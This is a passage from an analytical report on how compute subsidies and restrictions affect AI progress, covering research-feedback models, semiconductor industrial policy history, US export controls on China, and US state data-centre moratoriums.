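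If labour can easily replace compute, developers could get around much of a chip restriction by hiring people or using more AI systems as researchers, and a compute subsidy would add little that more staff could not. If it cannot, even a very large number of extra AI researchers would soon be waiting for chips to test their ideas. A restriction would then slow research considerably, and a subsidy for experimental compute would speed it up more than money for salaries.

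### Whether AI research could accelerate on fixed compute

In the model of Whitfill and his co-authors, if a government froze the amount of compute but research continued, algorithms would keep improving, but more and more slowly. If *β* is 1 and efficiency was tripling every year before the freeze, it would grow about 2.1-fold in the first year of the freeze, 1.5-fold in the second and 1.3-fold in the third.

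AI researchers could change this result. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) starts from a similar equation but makes labour the main input and lets AI supply it. The amount of AI labour equals the compute running it, *K*, multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, because better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers. The equation becomes:

d*A*/d*t* = *k* × *K*^*λ* × *A*^(1+*λ*−*β*)

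With a fixed number of chips, efficiency growth speeds up as efficiency rises if *λ* is greater than *β*, and slows down if *λ* is less than *β*. The paper calls the faster case an efficiency explosion, because the AI researchers become more numerous but not more intelligent, and treats it as a lower bound on what might happen. The equation leaves out experimental compute, so it assumes that the bottleneck Whitfill and Wu were trying to measure doesn't exist.

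Even in this case, restricting compute would slow progress. If *λ* is 1, halving the compute that runs AI researchers doubles the time needed to reach any given efficiency. If *λ* is 0.5, the time increases by about 40%. To do this, the restriction would have to cover inference inside AI companies, which limits on training runs do not cover.

Cunningham and colleagues examine whether the feedback is already strong enough to sustain itself. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. A new model that scores one point higher makes research more productive, which improves algorithms and raises the next model's score. If the next model's score rises by more than one point as a result, progress keeps accelerating on its own. They estimate that this requires each point to raise research productivity by at least 15%.

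Cunningham and colleagues think the actual figure has been about 9% a point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. More recently, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them four times as productive, which is about 9% a point, compounded over 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff's estimate is very likely too high, in which case the real figure is even further below the threshold. They also think each point has become more valuable over time, so an average since early 2025 may understate the current effect.

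The threshold is uncertain because it depends on the rate of algorithmic progress. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithms become three times as efficient each year. If the estimate of tenfold annual gains is right and research inputs grew no faster than they assume, the threshold falls to about 7%, and an effect of 9% would be enough for progress to sustain itself.

Weaker feedback would still make compute policy more powerful. At 9%, each point gained from extra compute would eventually add about 0.6 of a point through faster research. That gain would lead to a smaller one, and so on, bringing the total to about 2.4 points. A restriction that prevented the first point would also prevent the later gains. The calculation leaves out revenue, which could add to the effect because companies use income from better models to buy more chips.

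Tadepalli divides the feedback into two parts. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much research AI does with a given amount of inference compute. In the model, progress can keep accelerating on fixed compute only if both improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that people still have to do hold up the research, and if only capability improves, the same chips have to be spread across more and more tasks.

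Tadepalli calculates how many times capability and efficiency each double when cumulative research effort doubles. Each number has to be above one for acceleration to continue. The central estimate is 3.45 for capability but only 1.07 for efficiency, where the plausible range is 0.45 to 2.52. Both numbers exceed one in 49% of 200,000 simulations with different assumptions. Tadepalli warns that this is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the simulations only show how far the published estimates disagree.

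The efficiency estimate also comes from years when compute was growing. If most algorithmic progress depends on scale, as Gundlach and colleagues argue, much of it might stop if compute were fixed. Counting only the 2.6-fold gain that did not depend on scale would put the return at about 0.1, far too low for continued acceleration. However, that gain is in training efficiency, while Tadepalli's model depends on the efficiency of running AI researchers. The model also leaves out the compute needed for experiments, so it could overestimate what AI researchers can do without more chips.

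Cunningham and colleagues describe a METR experiment that suggests extra AI labour may soon have less effect. METR had AI agents look for ways to train a small language model faster. The agents found the first improvements cheaply, but their progress levelled off after they had spent a few thousand dollars. People kept finding improvements at about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. The agents' result comes from a single run on one narrow task, and better agents might keep making progress for longer.

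Tadepalli recommends that governments that want to slow frontier AI focus on efficiency, because it is the weaker part of the feedback in 80% of the simulations. In the model, lowering the return by about 6% would prevent runaway progress at the central estimate, but it would have to fall by 60% at the top of the range. Regulators would first have to find out which figure is closer to the truth, and existing estimates of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten. A limit on the number of chips companies may use to run AI researchers would be easier to check than a limit on efficiency improvements.

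## Whether public support for semiconductors has already sped AI up

Sastry and colleagues write that some compute policies "have likely already accelerated AI progress". Their example is government support for chipmaking, which they think made it easier for companies to lower costs, invest in research and produce more. They don't estimate how much faster AI has progressed as a result, so it is unclear how strongly this history supports the case for new subsidies.

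The one study they cite, Chen, Lin and Chu's *Facilitators of national innovation policy in a SME-dominated country* (2013), describes how two publicly supported institutions helped Taiwan's small firms build a high-tech industry. The Industrial Technology Research Institute (ITRI) develops technology and passes it on to companies, while the Hsinchu Science Park gives them a place to cluster. Together they helped small firms obtain technology, find skilled people and start new businesses. As a case study of one country, the paper cannot show what the industry would have become without that help, and it was published too early to measure any effect on the AI models of the following decade.

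Sastry and colleagues cite the article only for the benefit to manufacturers. The step from there to faster AI is their own inference, and it requires four things to be true:

- Public support paid for factories or research that companies would otherwise have built later or not at all.
- The extra factories or research made chips better or cheaper sooner.
- AI developers used more compute as a result.
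- The extra compute brought more capable AI sooner.

Fairly good evidence links compute to capability, since time horizons have lengthened in step with compute. Most of the doubt is about the earlier steps, from public support to compute.

### The first customers

An integrated circuit puts many transistors on one piece of silicon. Through the 1960s the American military bought most of the integrated circuits produced, including 72% of those made in 1965 (Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues, 2026, *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector*). NASA, which needed small, light computers for the Apollo missions, was another early customer. Military and NASA orders let manufacturers learn to mass-produce the new technology.

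The military also made its contractors share technology, and strict antitrust policy helped spread it further. Some of the public money went into dead ends. The Army, Navy and Air Force each funded a different way of connecting more transistors before silicon integrated circuits proved the best.

The 72% share shows how much the young industry depended on one customer, but we can't infer from it how soon commercial buyers would have taken over. Two private companies, Texas Instruments and Fairchild, had invented the integrated circuit, and computer makers had their own reasons to want it. Military orders may have brought mass production forward by a few years or by many. Goldberg and colleagues call government support critical in this period, based on historical accounts, but don't estimate how much sooner mass production came because of it.

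### How followers caught up

The governments of Japan, South Korea and Taiwan made chipmaking profitable and also helped companies get foreign technology. Japan's trade ministry decided which firms could license it and guaranteed the payments. The ministry forced changes that favoured the Japanese firm in 40% of the agreements submitted for approval. South Korea's government paid for most of the country's semiconductor research through the 1980s, and its public laboratory pushed large companies such as Samsung towards more advanced products.

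Taiwan relied on the state most, because its companies were too small to take the risk themselves. The industry began when ITRI acquired chipmaking technology from the American company RCA, as Lo, Liou and Yuan (2005) explain in *Organisation innovation and entrepreneurship*. Members of the team that handled the transfer trained in ITRI's laboratories and then moved to new companies in the Hsinchu park. Many later became chief executives. The government also ran a pilot factory, which developed the technology until private firms could take it over.

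One of the new companies was TSMC, which the Taiwanese government established in 1987. At the time, the large chip companies designed, made and sold their own products. TSMC made chips to other companies' designs, so a new firm could enter the market without building a factory. According to the National Research Council's *Panel 4* (2003), this model helped start a rapid increase in the number of "fabless" companies, which design chips but don't manufacture them. Fabless firms, including Nvidia, now make up about 90% of semiconductor companies.

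TSMC has the clearest connection to AI of all the historical cases, because it makes most of the world's advanced chips. Goldberg and colleagues suggest that the fabless model might not have grown as it did without early subsidies. Experience in private industry also mattered, as most of TSMC's managers had worked with its founder, Morris Chang, at Texas Instruments, according to research quoted in the National Academies' *Taiwan’s Industrial Technology Research Institute*. Without public support, Chang might have found other backers, or another company might have become a foundry a few years later. Without any foundry, Nvidia would have had to build factories or depend on companies that also sold competing chips.

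China's experience shows that money alone is not enough to build a leading chip industry. Its government has supported chipmaking since the 1960s, using many of the same methods as its neighbours, but Goldberg and colleagues find that China has not reached the frontier in any part of the supply chain. They favour the political scientist John Minnich's explanation, which is that until the 2010s China's domestic market was too small to persuade foreign firms to trade technology for access to it. Goldberg and colleagues found no country other than the United States that built a chip industry without substantial foreign technology. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan were American allies, so their success depended partly on the willingness of American firms to share technology.

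The effect of subsidies is hard to separate from other influences because nearly every government used them. Howell's *Competing Programs* reports that government policy played an important role in every country where a semiconductor industry emerged. If so, there is no unsupported industry to compare with the others. Historians can trace how public bodies helped particular companies, but they can't observe how quickly chips would have improved without any government involvement.

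### Research on transistors and lithography

Publicly funded research has also shaped the chips that AI developers use. In the late 1990s DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funded work at the University of California, Berkeley, on the FinFET, a transistor with a raised fin that keeps it from leaking too much current as engineers make it smaller. Intel began selling chips with FinFETs in 2012, and Nvidia began using them in its data-centre chips in 2016, almost two decades after the Berkeley work began. Engineers at Hitachi in Japan had built a similar device in 1989, so FinFETs might have reached factories without DARPA's funding, though perhaps later.

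Extreme ultraviolet lithography followed a similar path. American national laboratories did much of the early research, and when the government cut its funding in the 1990s, Intel and other chipmakers paid them to continue. Companies were willing to pay once the method looked promising, but public money had helped it get that far. Factories didn't use it for large-scale production until 2019. Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, was still made without it, while the H100, released in 2022, was made with it. Public research on this technology therefore cannot explain AI progress before the H100, although it may explain some of the progress since.

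The best-known American programme of this kind is SEMATECH, a research consortium that 14 chipmakers formed in 1987 with about $100 million a year from the government. Howell reports that programmes like it are widely admired abroad and that Japan and the European Union were copying them on a large scale. This admiration is weak evidence that SEMATECH worked, though, since the American industry might have recovered from Japanese competition without it.

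*High-tech R&D subsidies* (Irwin and Klenow, 1996) compared the research spending of SEMATECH's members with that of other American chip companies before and after the consortium began. Members cut their spending by about 9%, or roughly $300 million a year, three times the government's contribution. They may have avoided duplicating one another's work and so learned as much for less money. But companies that save money by cooperating have good reason to pay for the cooperation themselves. The result therefore suggests that SEMATECH made research more efficient, but gives little reason to think the subsidy produced research that would not have happened without it. It is also not direct evidence of any effect on chip prices or performance.

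### Learning by doing

A subsidy that increases chip production now can make chips cheaper later, even without a new invention, because manufacturers improve with practice. Economists call this learning by doing. Engineers find the causes of defects, adjust their machines and get more working chips from each wafer, the disc of silicon on which a factory makes many chips at once.

Goldberg and colleagues estimated its strength from 17,089 survey responses by fabless firms about the wafers they bought from 2004 to 2019. The responses cover about a fifth of all wafers made for such firms. In a simplified version of their model, the cost of making a wafer depends on the manufacturer's experience, *H*:

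cost = constant × *H*^(−0.36)

*H* = 1 + own past output of this generation + 0.18 × own past output of other generations + 0.14 × other countries' past output of this generation

The full model also accounts for wages, the complexity of each chip and changes in the price of materials. A manufacturer learns about seven times as much from making a wafer itself as from one made abroad. But other countries together often make more than seven times as many wafers as any single manufacturer, so a manufacturer can learn more from them in total. Newcomers benefit most, since a newcomer starts with the equivalent of 140,000 wafers of experience if factories abroad have already made a million wafers of the same generation.

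The estimated benefit depends heavily on whose experience counts:

| Experience included | Fall in cost when experience doubles | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Own output of the same generation | 4.5% | 3.6–5.4% |
| Also own output of other generations | 12.4% | 6.3–18.1% |
| Also output in other countries | 22.3% | 16.4–27.9% |

Goldberg and colleagues prefer the highest estimate, which fits what people in the industry say and the 20 to 30% that Irwin and Klenow found for memory chips in 1994. A subsidy that increased experience by 10% would lower costs by about 3.4% at the highest rate, but by only 0.6% at the lowest.

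The evidence for learning across borders comes mainly from the prices that latecomers charge. When Chinese factories began making 90-nanometre chips, for example, they charged less than Taiwanese and Japanese factories had when they started. In the model, part of that difference counts as knowledge from earlier producers. Low prices could also reflect low quality, but buyers surveyed from 2005 to 2008 reported high yields (the share of chips that work) from Chinese factories. Those factories mostly made older designs, though, which are easier to get right. The Chinese government may also have subsidised early production until costs came down, in which case the model would count the effect of a subsidy as learning. Goldberg and colleagues cannot rule this out, though they find similar prices for latecomers in other countries.

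If knowledge crosses borders, a subsidy in one country can help manufacturers in another. Japanese support for a factory could have lowered TSMC's costs, and so the price of AI chips. But the knowledge probably travels through customers, equipment suppliers and technology agreements, so companies and governments can block it. If they do, a subsidy may mostly take business from foreign rivals, or shift production to less efficient factories, without speeding up the industry as a whole.

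Goldberg and colleagues also use the model to roughly estimate production subsidies. After accounting for wages and other known costs, they treat any remaining cost difference between countries as a subsidy. By this measure, subsidies lowered production costs relative to Taiwan by amounts ranging from 4.3% in the United States to 6.8% in Japan. A better-run factory or cheaper electricity could produce the same difference, so these figures may overstate the subsidies.

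For AI, the larger problem is that the figures are relative to Taiwan, where TSMC makes most AI chips, so they cannot show how much Taiwan's own support lowered TSMC's costs. Goldberg and colleagues found no new Taiwanese chip policies between 2010 and 2022, but a 2019 OECD report named Taiwan as one of the main sources of support for chip companies.

The survey data leave out memory chips, which have recently limited the supply of AI hardware. They also end in 2019, before most of the growth in spending on AI. Goldberg and colleagues plan to use the model in future research to simulate what would have happened with different subsidies. The most detailed recent study of semiconductor subsidies therefore does not estimate how much sooner the subsidies led to better chips.

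### What cheaper chips are worth to AI

The possible effect on AI can still be bounded with some arithmetic. Suppose the price-performance of chips improves 1.35-fold a year, which means it doubles about every 2.3 years, and training compute grows 4.5-fold a year. Both numbers are close to Epoch AI's estimates. Because the two effects multiply, the share due to cheaper chips is a ratio of logarithms:

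ln 1.35 / ln 4.5 = 0.30 / 1.50 = 0.20

Cheaper computation therefore accounts for about a fifth of the growth. Nearly all the rest comes from developers spending more on each run, with a smaller contribution from longer training.

Suppose public support had made every generation of AI chips arrive two years earlier. A dollar would then buy 1.35², or 1.82, times as much computation, which is equivalent to about five months of growth in training compute. A subsidy that achieved this would be remarkable, since it would have to advance the whole industry by about one generation.

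An ordinary production subsidy would do much less. If a subsidy cut manufacturing costs by 6.8%, the largest difference that Goldberg and colleagues found, and the price of AI chips fell by the same percentage, the saving would be worth about two and a half weeks of compute growth. The price would probably fall by less, because customers also pay for memory, packaging and the designer's profit margin, not just the cost of manufacturing the processor. When chips are scarce, the designer could also keep the saving instead of lowering the price.

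These estimates assume that AI companies would have increased their spending on the same schedule regardless of what chips cost. That is reasonable for the last few years, when investors have been willing to pay for ever larger clusters, but less so for earlier decades. Before about 2010, the compute used for training grew roughly as fast as chips improved, because researchers' budgets changed little. A year's delay in chips during that period would have delayed the compute researchers could afford by nearly a year.

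Cheap hardware also helped start the investment in AI. Sastry and colleagues trace the beginning of deep learning, around 2010 to 2012, to researchers' use of graphics processors, which companies had developed for computer graphics. Early results on these chips gave companies a reason to invest more. If affordable graphics processors had arrived five years later, the results and the investment might have been delayed as well.

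The effect of early support therefore lies somewhere between two extremes:

| How much sooner chips arrived | Time gained if AI spending would have grown on the same schedule | Time gained if AI spending had to wait for cheap chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2.4 months | 1 year |
| 2 years | 5 months | 2 years |
| 5 years | 12 months | 5 years |
| 10 years | 2 years | 10 years |

This is why the military orders of the 1960s or the founding of TSMC could have affected AI more than far larger subsidies today. They came before the industry could support itself, and every later generation of chips built on what manufacturers learned. A subsidy in the 2020s adds to an industry that already has huge private demand. But nobody has a good estimate for the first column. Even the head start from early support may have shrunk by the time AI developers needed it, because computer makers and video-game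 players were also paying for better chips, and private progress could have caught up.

### Why recent subsidies came too late

Most of the large subsidy programmes are too new to explain the AI progress of the past decade, because governments announced them after deep learning was well established. Goldberg and colleagues list the major semiconductor policies announced between 2011 and 2022. Among those with a stated value, policies from 2020 onwards total about $150 billion and earlier ones about $52 billion. A Chinese fund set up in 2014 accounts for $47 billion of the earlier total, which leaves less than $5 billion in the rest of the world before 2020. The list omits smaller programmes and much routine tax relief, and the OECD found that large companies such as Samsung and Intel received substantial support in those years.

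The Chips Act, which Congress passed in 2022, is the largest recent test of public support in the United States. It provided grants and loans for factories and research, and a new tax credit for investment, according to the NBER's *A Global Perspective on Industrial Policy and the Semiconductor Industry*. About $39 billion was for manufacturing. Bown and Wang (2024) put the cost of a new chip factory at around $20 billion, so that money would pay for only about two. The government has instead paid a small part of the cost of many projects.

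President Biden signed the law that August, seven months before OpenAI released GPT-4. Factories take years to build, so any built with the law's support could not have supplied chips for GPT-4 or its immediate successors. The most advanced result so far is TSMC's first factory in Arizona, which began volume production in late 2024. In October 2025, Nvidia and TSMC presented the first wafer made there for Blackwell, the generation of AI chips after the H100.

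It is unclear how much of this production would have happened without the subsidy, in Arizona or elsewhere. TSMC announced the Arizona factory in 2020, two years before the law passed, although it was already hoping for American support. Its final grant agreement, for up to $6.6 billion, came in November 2024, when the first factory was almost ready. The grant covered about a tenth of the $65 billion TSMC then planned to invest in Arizona. The subsidy may have persuaded TSMC to build more in the United States, but without it the company could have added some of the same capacity in Taiwan. In that case, the subsidy for that capacity would have made the supply of chips more secure without increasing it.

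In addition, the Arizona factory makes processors, which have been less scarce than memory and packaging. Chips Act money for memory and packaging will take longer to have an effect. Micron has said its new memory factory in Idaho will begin production in 2027, and SK Hynix plans to open a packaging plant for high-bandwidth memory in Indiana in 2028. If AI companies are still short of memory then, these projects could add more to the supply of AI compute than the Arizona factory has.

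Intel received the largest award, but in August 2025 the government agreed to turn the remaining payments into a stake of about 10% in the company. That gave Intel cash when it was losing money, which may have kept some of its projects going. Nvidia, Google and Amazon still rely mainly on TSMC, so the investment has not yet added much to the supply of frontier AI chips.

### How strong the claim is

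| Link | Evidence for it | Main weakness | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support led to more factories or research | Military orders in the 1960s; Taiwan's public laboratories and TSMC | No country without support for comparison; SEMATECH's members cut their own research spending | Strong for the early industry, weak for recent subsidies |
| Chips became better or cheaper sooner | Costs fall as manufacturers gain experience; public research on transistors and lithography | Nobody has estimated how many years support saved | Moderate |
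| AI developers used more compute | Cheap graphics processors helped start deep learning | Spending accounts for about four-fifths of recent growth in training compute | Moderate for early support, weak for recent subsidies |
| AI progressed faster | Time horizons have risen with compute | Growth in research staff may explain some of the trend | Fairly strong |

Sastry and colleagues are probably right that public support has sped AI up, if that includes the support that helped create the semiconductor industry. It could have sped AI up by anywhere from a few months to several years. The subsidies of the 2020s have probably had almost no effect on AI progress so far. The new memory and packaging plants will be a better test of whether public support speeds AI up than anything built under the Chips Act yet.

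## What limits on compute have done so far

No government has yet capped compute to slow AI as a whole, so the evidence on restriction comes from limits that governments set for other reasons and from shortages. The United States has kept its best chips from Chinese developers since 2022. In 2026 several American states stopped approving large data centres, mostly because of electricity bills and water use. Memory chips and grid power have been scarce in many places, and credit became harder to get in the autumn of 2026.

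### Export controls on China

Export controls have brought Chinese developers closer to a compute cap than any other frontier developers. But Chinese developers can still read foreign research and rent chips abroad, and the controls redirect chips to other customers more than they reduce the world's total.

| Date | Main change in the American rules |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Bars sales of the most capable AI chips to China and restricts sales of chipmaking equipment |
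| October 2023 | Extends the ban to slightly weaker chips that Nvidia had designed for China |
| December 2024 | Adds high-bandwidth memory |
| January 2025 | Requires licences for advanced chips in most of the world (the AI Diffusion Rule) |
| December 2025 | Allows sales of Nvidia's H200 to selected Chinese customers |
| November 2026 | Requires licences for chips used to rent large amounts of compute to Chinese companies |

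The AI Diffusion Rule exempted certain allies and small orders, according to Semafor's *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence* (2025), but it had no practical effect. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and repealed it in November 2026, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026).

Allowing H200 sales to China was a partial retreat. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reports that officials hoped selling China a chip one generation old, with a 25% duty, would weaken China's drive to make its own chips. The Council on Foreign Relations warned that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029.

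The newest rule covers compute that Chinese companies use without importing chips. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), it applies when a data centre anywhere gives such companies access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's total processing performance is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each value. For an H100, this is 1,979 × 8, or 15,832, so the limit is about 758 H100s. At half their rated speed, that many chips would need about five months to perform 10^25 operations, half of what GPT-4 took to train. A Chinese company could still rent smaller amounts at several unconnected sites, which would be more useful for inference and small experiments than for a large training run.

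### China's share of the world's compute

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records to estimate that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself. An earlier Epoch AI count of large clusters put China's share at 15% in May 2025. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts it at 11%, measured by power. These estimates use different methods, so they don't show whether China's share has risen or fallen.

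They also leave out the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Singh, in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, cites an estimate from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026. If chips inside China are 10% of the world total and supply the other three-quarters of China's compute, Chinese companies can use about 13% of the world total.

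Smuggling has also weakened the controls. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate of 660,000 is about a third of China's compute, which implies a total of roughly two million. Three million H200s, which are as fast as H100s, would have more than doubled that total. Stanford HAI (2026) reports that world AI compute has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, a country that lost a third of its compute would need about four months to replace it.

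It is much harder to say how many chips China would have without the controls, because its developers also have less money to spend. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth of the AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic combined. The chip shortage may be one reason they earn less, since a company that lacks chips can serve fewer customers.

Forecasts of China's share of world compute disagree. Europe 2031 assumes it will rise to about 15% by 2031. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) cites a projection by the research firm IDC that implies China's compute will grow only 39% a year between 2025 and 2028. At that rate, China's share would shrink quickly if the world total kept tripling.

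### China's own chips

Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, is making more of them but remains far behind Nvidia. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. The 2026 chips would have about as much computing power as 880,000 Nvidia H100s, which is less than 4% of Nvidia's output, equal to 23 million H100s.

Memory is the main limit, and many of Huawei's chips still use foreign memory:

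| Huawei chip | Estimated output in 2026 | Likely source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower Chinese memory |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Samsung memory stockpiled in 2024, and memory smuggled in 2025 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese high-bandwidth memory |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled high-bandwidth memory |

About a third of the chips depend on memory that the United States has tried to keep out of China. Epoch AI assumes in its model that the stockpile will run out in 2026, two years after the United States restricted memory sales. The full effect on Huawei's output, and on any Chinese models that depend on it, should therefore appear in 2027 or later. If Huawei had to rely only on Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

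The equipment controls work even more slowly. Without the most advanced lithography machines, Huawei's manufacturer SMIC probably can't make chips more advanced than the 5-nanometre class this decade, while TSMC can fit about twice as many transistors into the same area. Huawei partly compensates by connecting more chips together. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a site in Inner Mongolia with the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, about as much compute as the world's largest AI data centre had in August 2024. The largest site today, SpaceX's Colossus 2, has about fourteen times as much.

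The controls have also given Chinese chipmakers customers who might otherwise have bought from Nvidia or Samsung. The memory maker CXMT was worth about 500 billion yuan after its first day of trading in July 2026, and ByteDance has since signed a $7 billion supply agreement with it. Chinese regulators considered letting companies import H200s only if they also bought Chinese chips. China's investment in its own industry reduces what any future American restriction can achieve.

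### How Chinese developers have adapted

When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, many people took its low reported training cost of about $6 million as a sign that export controls had failed. In an interview with ChinaTalk, Dario Amodei replied that the cost of a model of a given quality was already falling about fourfold a year across the industry, and that DeepSeek was on the same trend. Amodei runs a competitor and supports the controls, but his figure is close to the threefold yearly gain other researchers have estimated. DeepSeek's innovations therefore don't prove that a chip shortage made its researchers unusually efficient, since they might have found the same methods with more chips.

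DeepSeek's later work gives a better idea of what Chinese hardware can do. In a leaked transcript of a July 2026 investor meeting, its founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly said the company had an allocation of about 16,000 Huawei chips, which he considered equal to 4,000 recent Nvidia chips. In *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*, the analyst Ryan Cunningham (2026) calculates that these could handle DeepSeek's current inference and much of its training after pre-training. He found no evidence that DeepSeek had used Huawei chips to pre-train its V4 model.

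Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says it did pre-train a large model, LongCat 2.0, on more than 50,000 Chinese chips. Outsiders can't verify this, but Ryan Cunningham finds it plausible. The model has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses only about 48 billion of them for each token, or short piece of text. A standard approximation gives the training compute:

6 × 48 billion active parameters × 35 trillion tokens ≈ 1.0 × 10^25 operations

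He estimates that the final run took about 33 days. Meituan said memory was the main bottleneck, and it designed the model to calculate less and look up more stored patterns. LongCat performs about as well as the smaller, cheaper models of leading American developers.

Adapting to these limits has required more chips or more time. Ryan Cunningham estimates that one Nvidia GB300 chip does the work of three to five Huawei chips in inference and eight to ten in frontier training. A training run the size of the one for Moonshot's Kimi K3 would take about 49 days on 50,000 of Huawei's newest chips, compared with five days on the same number of GB300s. A developer can wait an extra six weeks for one run, but slower chips also delay the experiments before it, which use most of a developer's research compute.

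Chinese developers still seem to prefer Nvidia for their most important training runs. Epoch AI attributes this partly to software for Chinese chips that is unstable and poorly documented. Singh reports that Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claimed in a post on X that DeepSeek, Moonshot and two other Chinese companies developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States does not allow them to import. The claim remains unproven. If he is right, some of the progress that people credit to adaptation came from getting around the controls.

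Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive* reports a 2025 claim from inside Huawei that Chinese chipmakers had largely overcome the American limits. Epoch AI's production estimates from a year later make that hard to believe. The evidence better supports Ryan Cunningham's conclusion that the controls slow Chinese developers and raise their costs, but increasingly affect how they design models more than whether they can build them.

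Nobody has measured how much faster Chinese AI would have advanced with unrestricted access to chips. As a rough illustration, if every developer's compute grows fivefold a year, a developer with a fifth as many chips as its competitors reaches any given amount of compute a year after they do. The delay stays at one year unless its compute also grows more slowly than theirs. The limits may even speed up AI progress outside China, because American developers get the memory that Chinese developers cannot buy and can copy any efficient methods that Chinese developers publish.

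### Data-centre pauses in New York and Texas

The state pauses resemble Senator Sanders's proposed national moratorium, but each applies to only one state, and none restricts chip production or existing data centres.

On 14 July 2026, New York enacted the first statewide moratorium on data centres. National Law Review's *New York Enacts First Statewide Moratorium on Data Centers* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul told the state's environmental agency to stop reviewing incomplete permit applications for data centres of 50 megawatts or more. Projects whose applications were already complete can proceed, local permits are unaffected, and sites used mainly for research, education, manufacturing or medicine are exempt. The pause should last about a year, while officials study the environmental effects and write standards. Fifty megawatts can power fewer than 40,000 H100s, so the threshold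 covers any site large enough for frontier training but still allows many smaller ones.

Texas matters more because developers are building so much there. On 3 August Governor Greg Abbott stopped new data centres from connecting to the state's main grid until regulators had audited them. Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers* (2026) reports that large customers had asked for 474 gigawatts, over five times the state's record demand, and that about 90% of the requests came from data centres. Jacobs notes in *Texas hits pause on 1,800 data center projects* that sites with their own power were exempt. CNA's *Texas data centers face uncertain future after Hinojosa wins governor’s race* reports that Abbott later imposed a temporary ban on air permits. That could affect sites that planned to generate their own power from gas.

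The figure of 474 gigawatts greatly overstates how much capacity the pause could hold back. Zeitlin's *What a Bluer Texas Means for Energy and Data Centers* cites a count by the research firm Modo Energy of 25 gigawatts of projects under construction, 4.6 with permits, and 90 that companies have only announced or begun to study. Regulators had earlier asked 377 data-centre companies about their power and water use, and only 28 replied.

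Gina Hinojosa, who defeated Abbott in November and takes office on 19 January 2027, wants to stop all new approvals until the legislature passes protections for residents. Infobae's *Texas mantendrá congelados los nuevos centros de datos* (2026) lists union labour, protection of local water, and companies paying for the power infrastructure they need among her conditions. She has said permits already issued will remain valid. The legislature sits until May. Energy News Beat's *Hinojosa Wants a Moratorium on New Data-Center Permits* describes a Senate bill, backed by a majority of senators, whose rules would take effect on 1 September. If she waited until then to resume approvals, Texas would have restricted them for almost 13 months.

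Other states are following. ITPro's *The great data center backlash threatens to disrupt the future* quotes a consultant who says the governors of New Hampshire, Connecticut and Oregon all announced pauses or refusals in a single week of September. Maine's legislature passed a moratorium in the spring, but the governor vetoed it. Lawsuits can also end local bans. TechRadar's *59% of American oppose AI data centers being built in their community* (2026) reports that Hill County in Texas withdrew a one-year ban after a developer sued.

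Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) counted at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, that local opposition blocked or delayed in the first quarter of 2026. TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) gives the count for the second quarter as 45 projects worth $68 billion. Together, the two quarters exceed the total for all of 2025, which was roughly $156 billion. The totals combine cancelled projects with ones that opened, or will open, a few months late. They also include projects that companies moved to another county, so they are a poor measure of how much compute the world has lost.

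### How much delay a state can cause

ITPro quotes a technology executive's summary of an estimate by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who reportedly put the effect of a one-year state moratorium on AI progress at "hours, not months". A rough check is possible. If world compute grows 3.3-fold a year and a moratorium removes a share *s* of it, the delay in years before the world reaches the same total is:

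delay = ln(1/(1 − *s*)) / ln 3.3

| Share of world compute lost | Delay |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 7 hours |
| 1% | 3 days |
| 10% | 32 days |
| 25% | 3 months |

Narayanan's figure is reasonable for a state that would have hosted a tiny part of the world's new compute, especially if companies build elsewhere. It would be too low for Texas if a ban there lasted for years. The table is also based on a one-time loss. If many states kept refusing permits, compute would grow more slowly every year and the delay would keep lengthening.

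A state pause would not affect frontier developers at first. A 100-megawatt American data centre takes about two years to build, so a site that lost its permit in the summer of 2026 would not have opened until mid-2028. Training a new model there would have taken months more, so the first models that a state pause could delay are those of late 2028 or 2029.

Investors reacted much sooner. Shares in CoreWeave, which builds data centres and rents out AI chips, fell by almost 19% within days of the Texas election, according to Zeitlin. A restriction can raise the cost of financing new sites long before it stops one from opening.

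### Shortages of memory, power and credit

Unplanned shortages are the closest existing test of a worldwide limit, because they affect developers in every country. But unlike a production quota, shortages give manufacturers a reason to expand.

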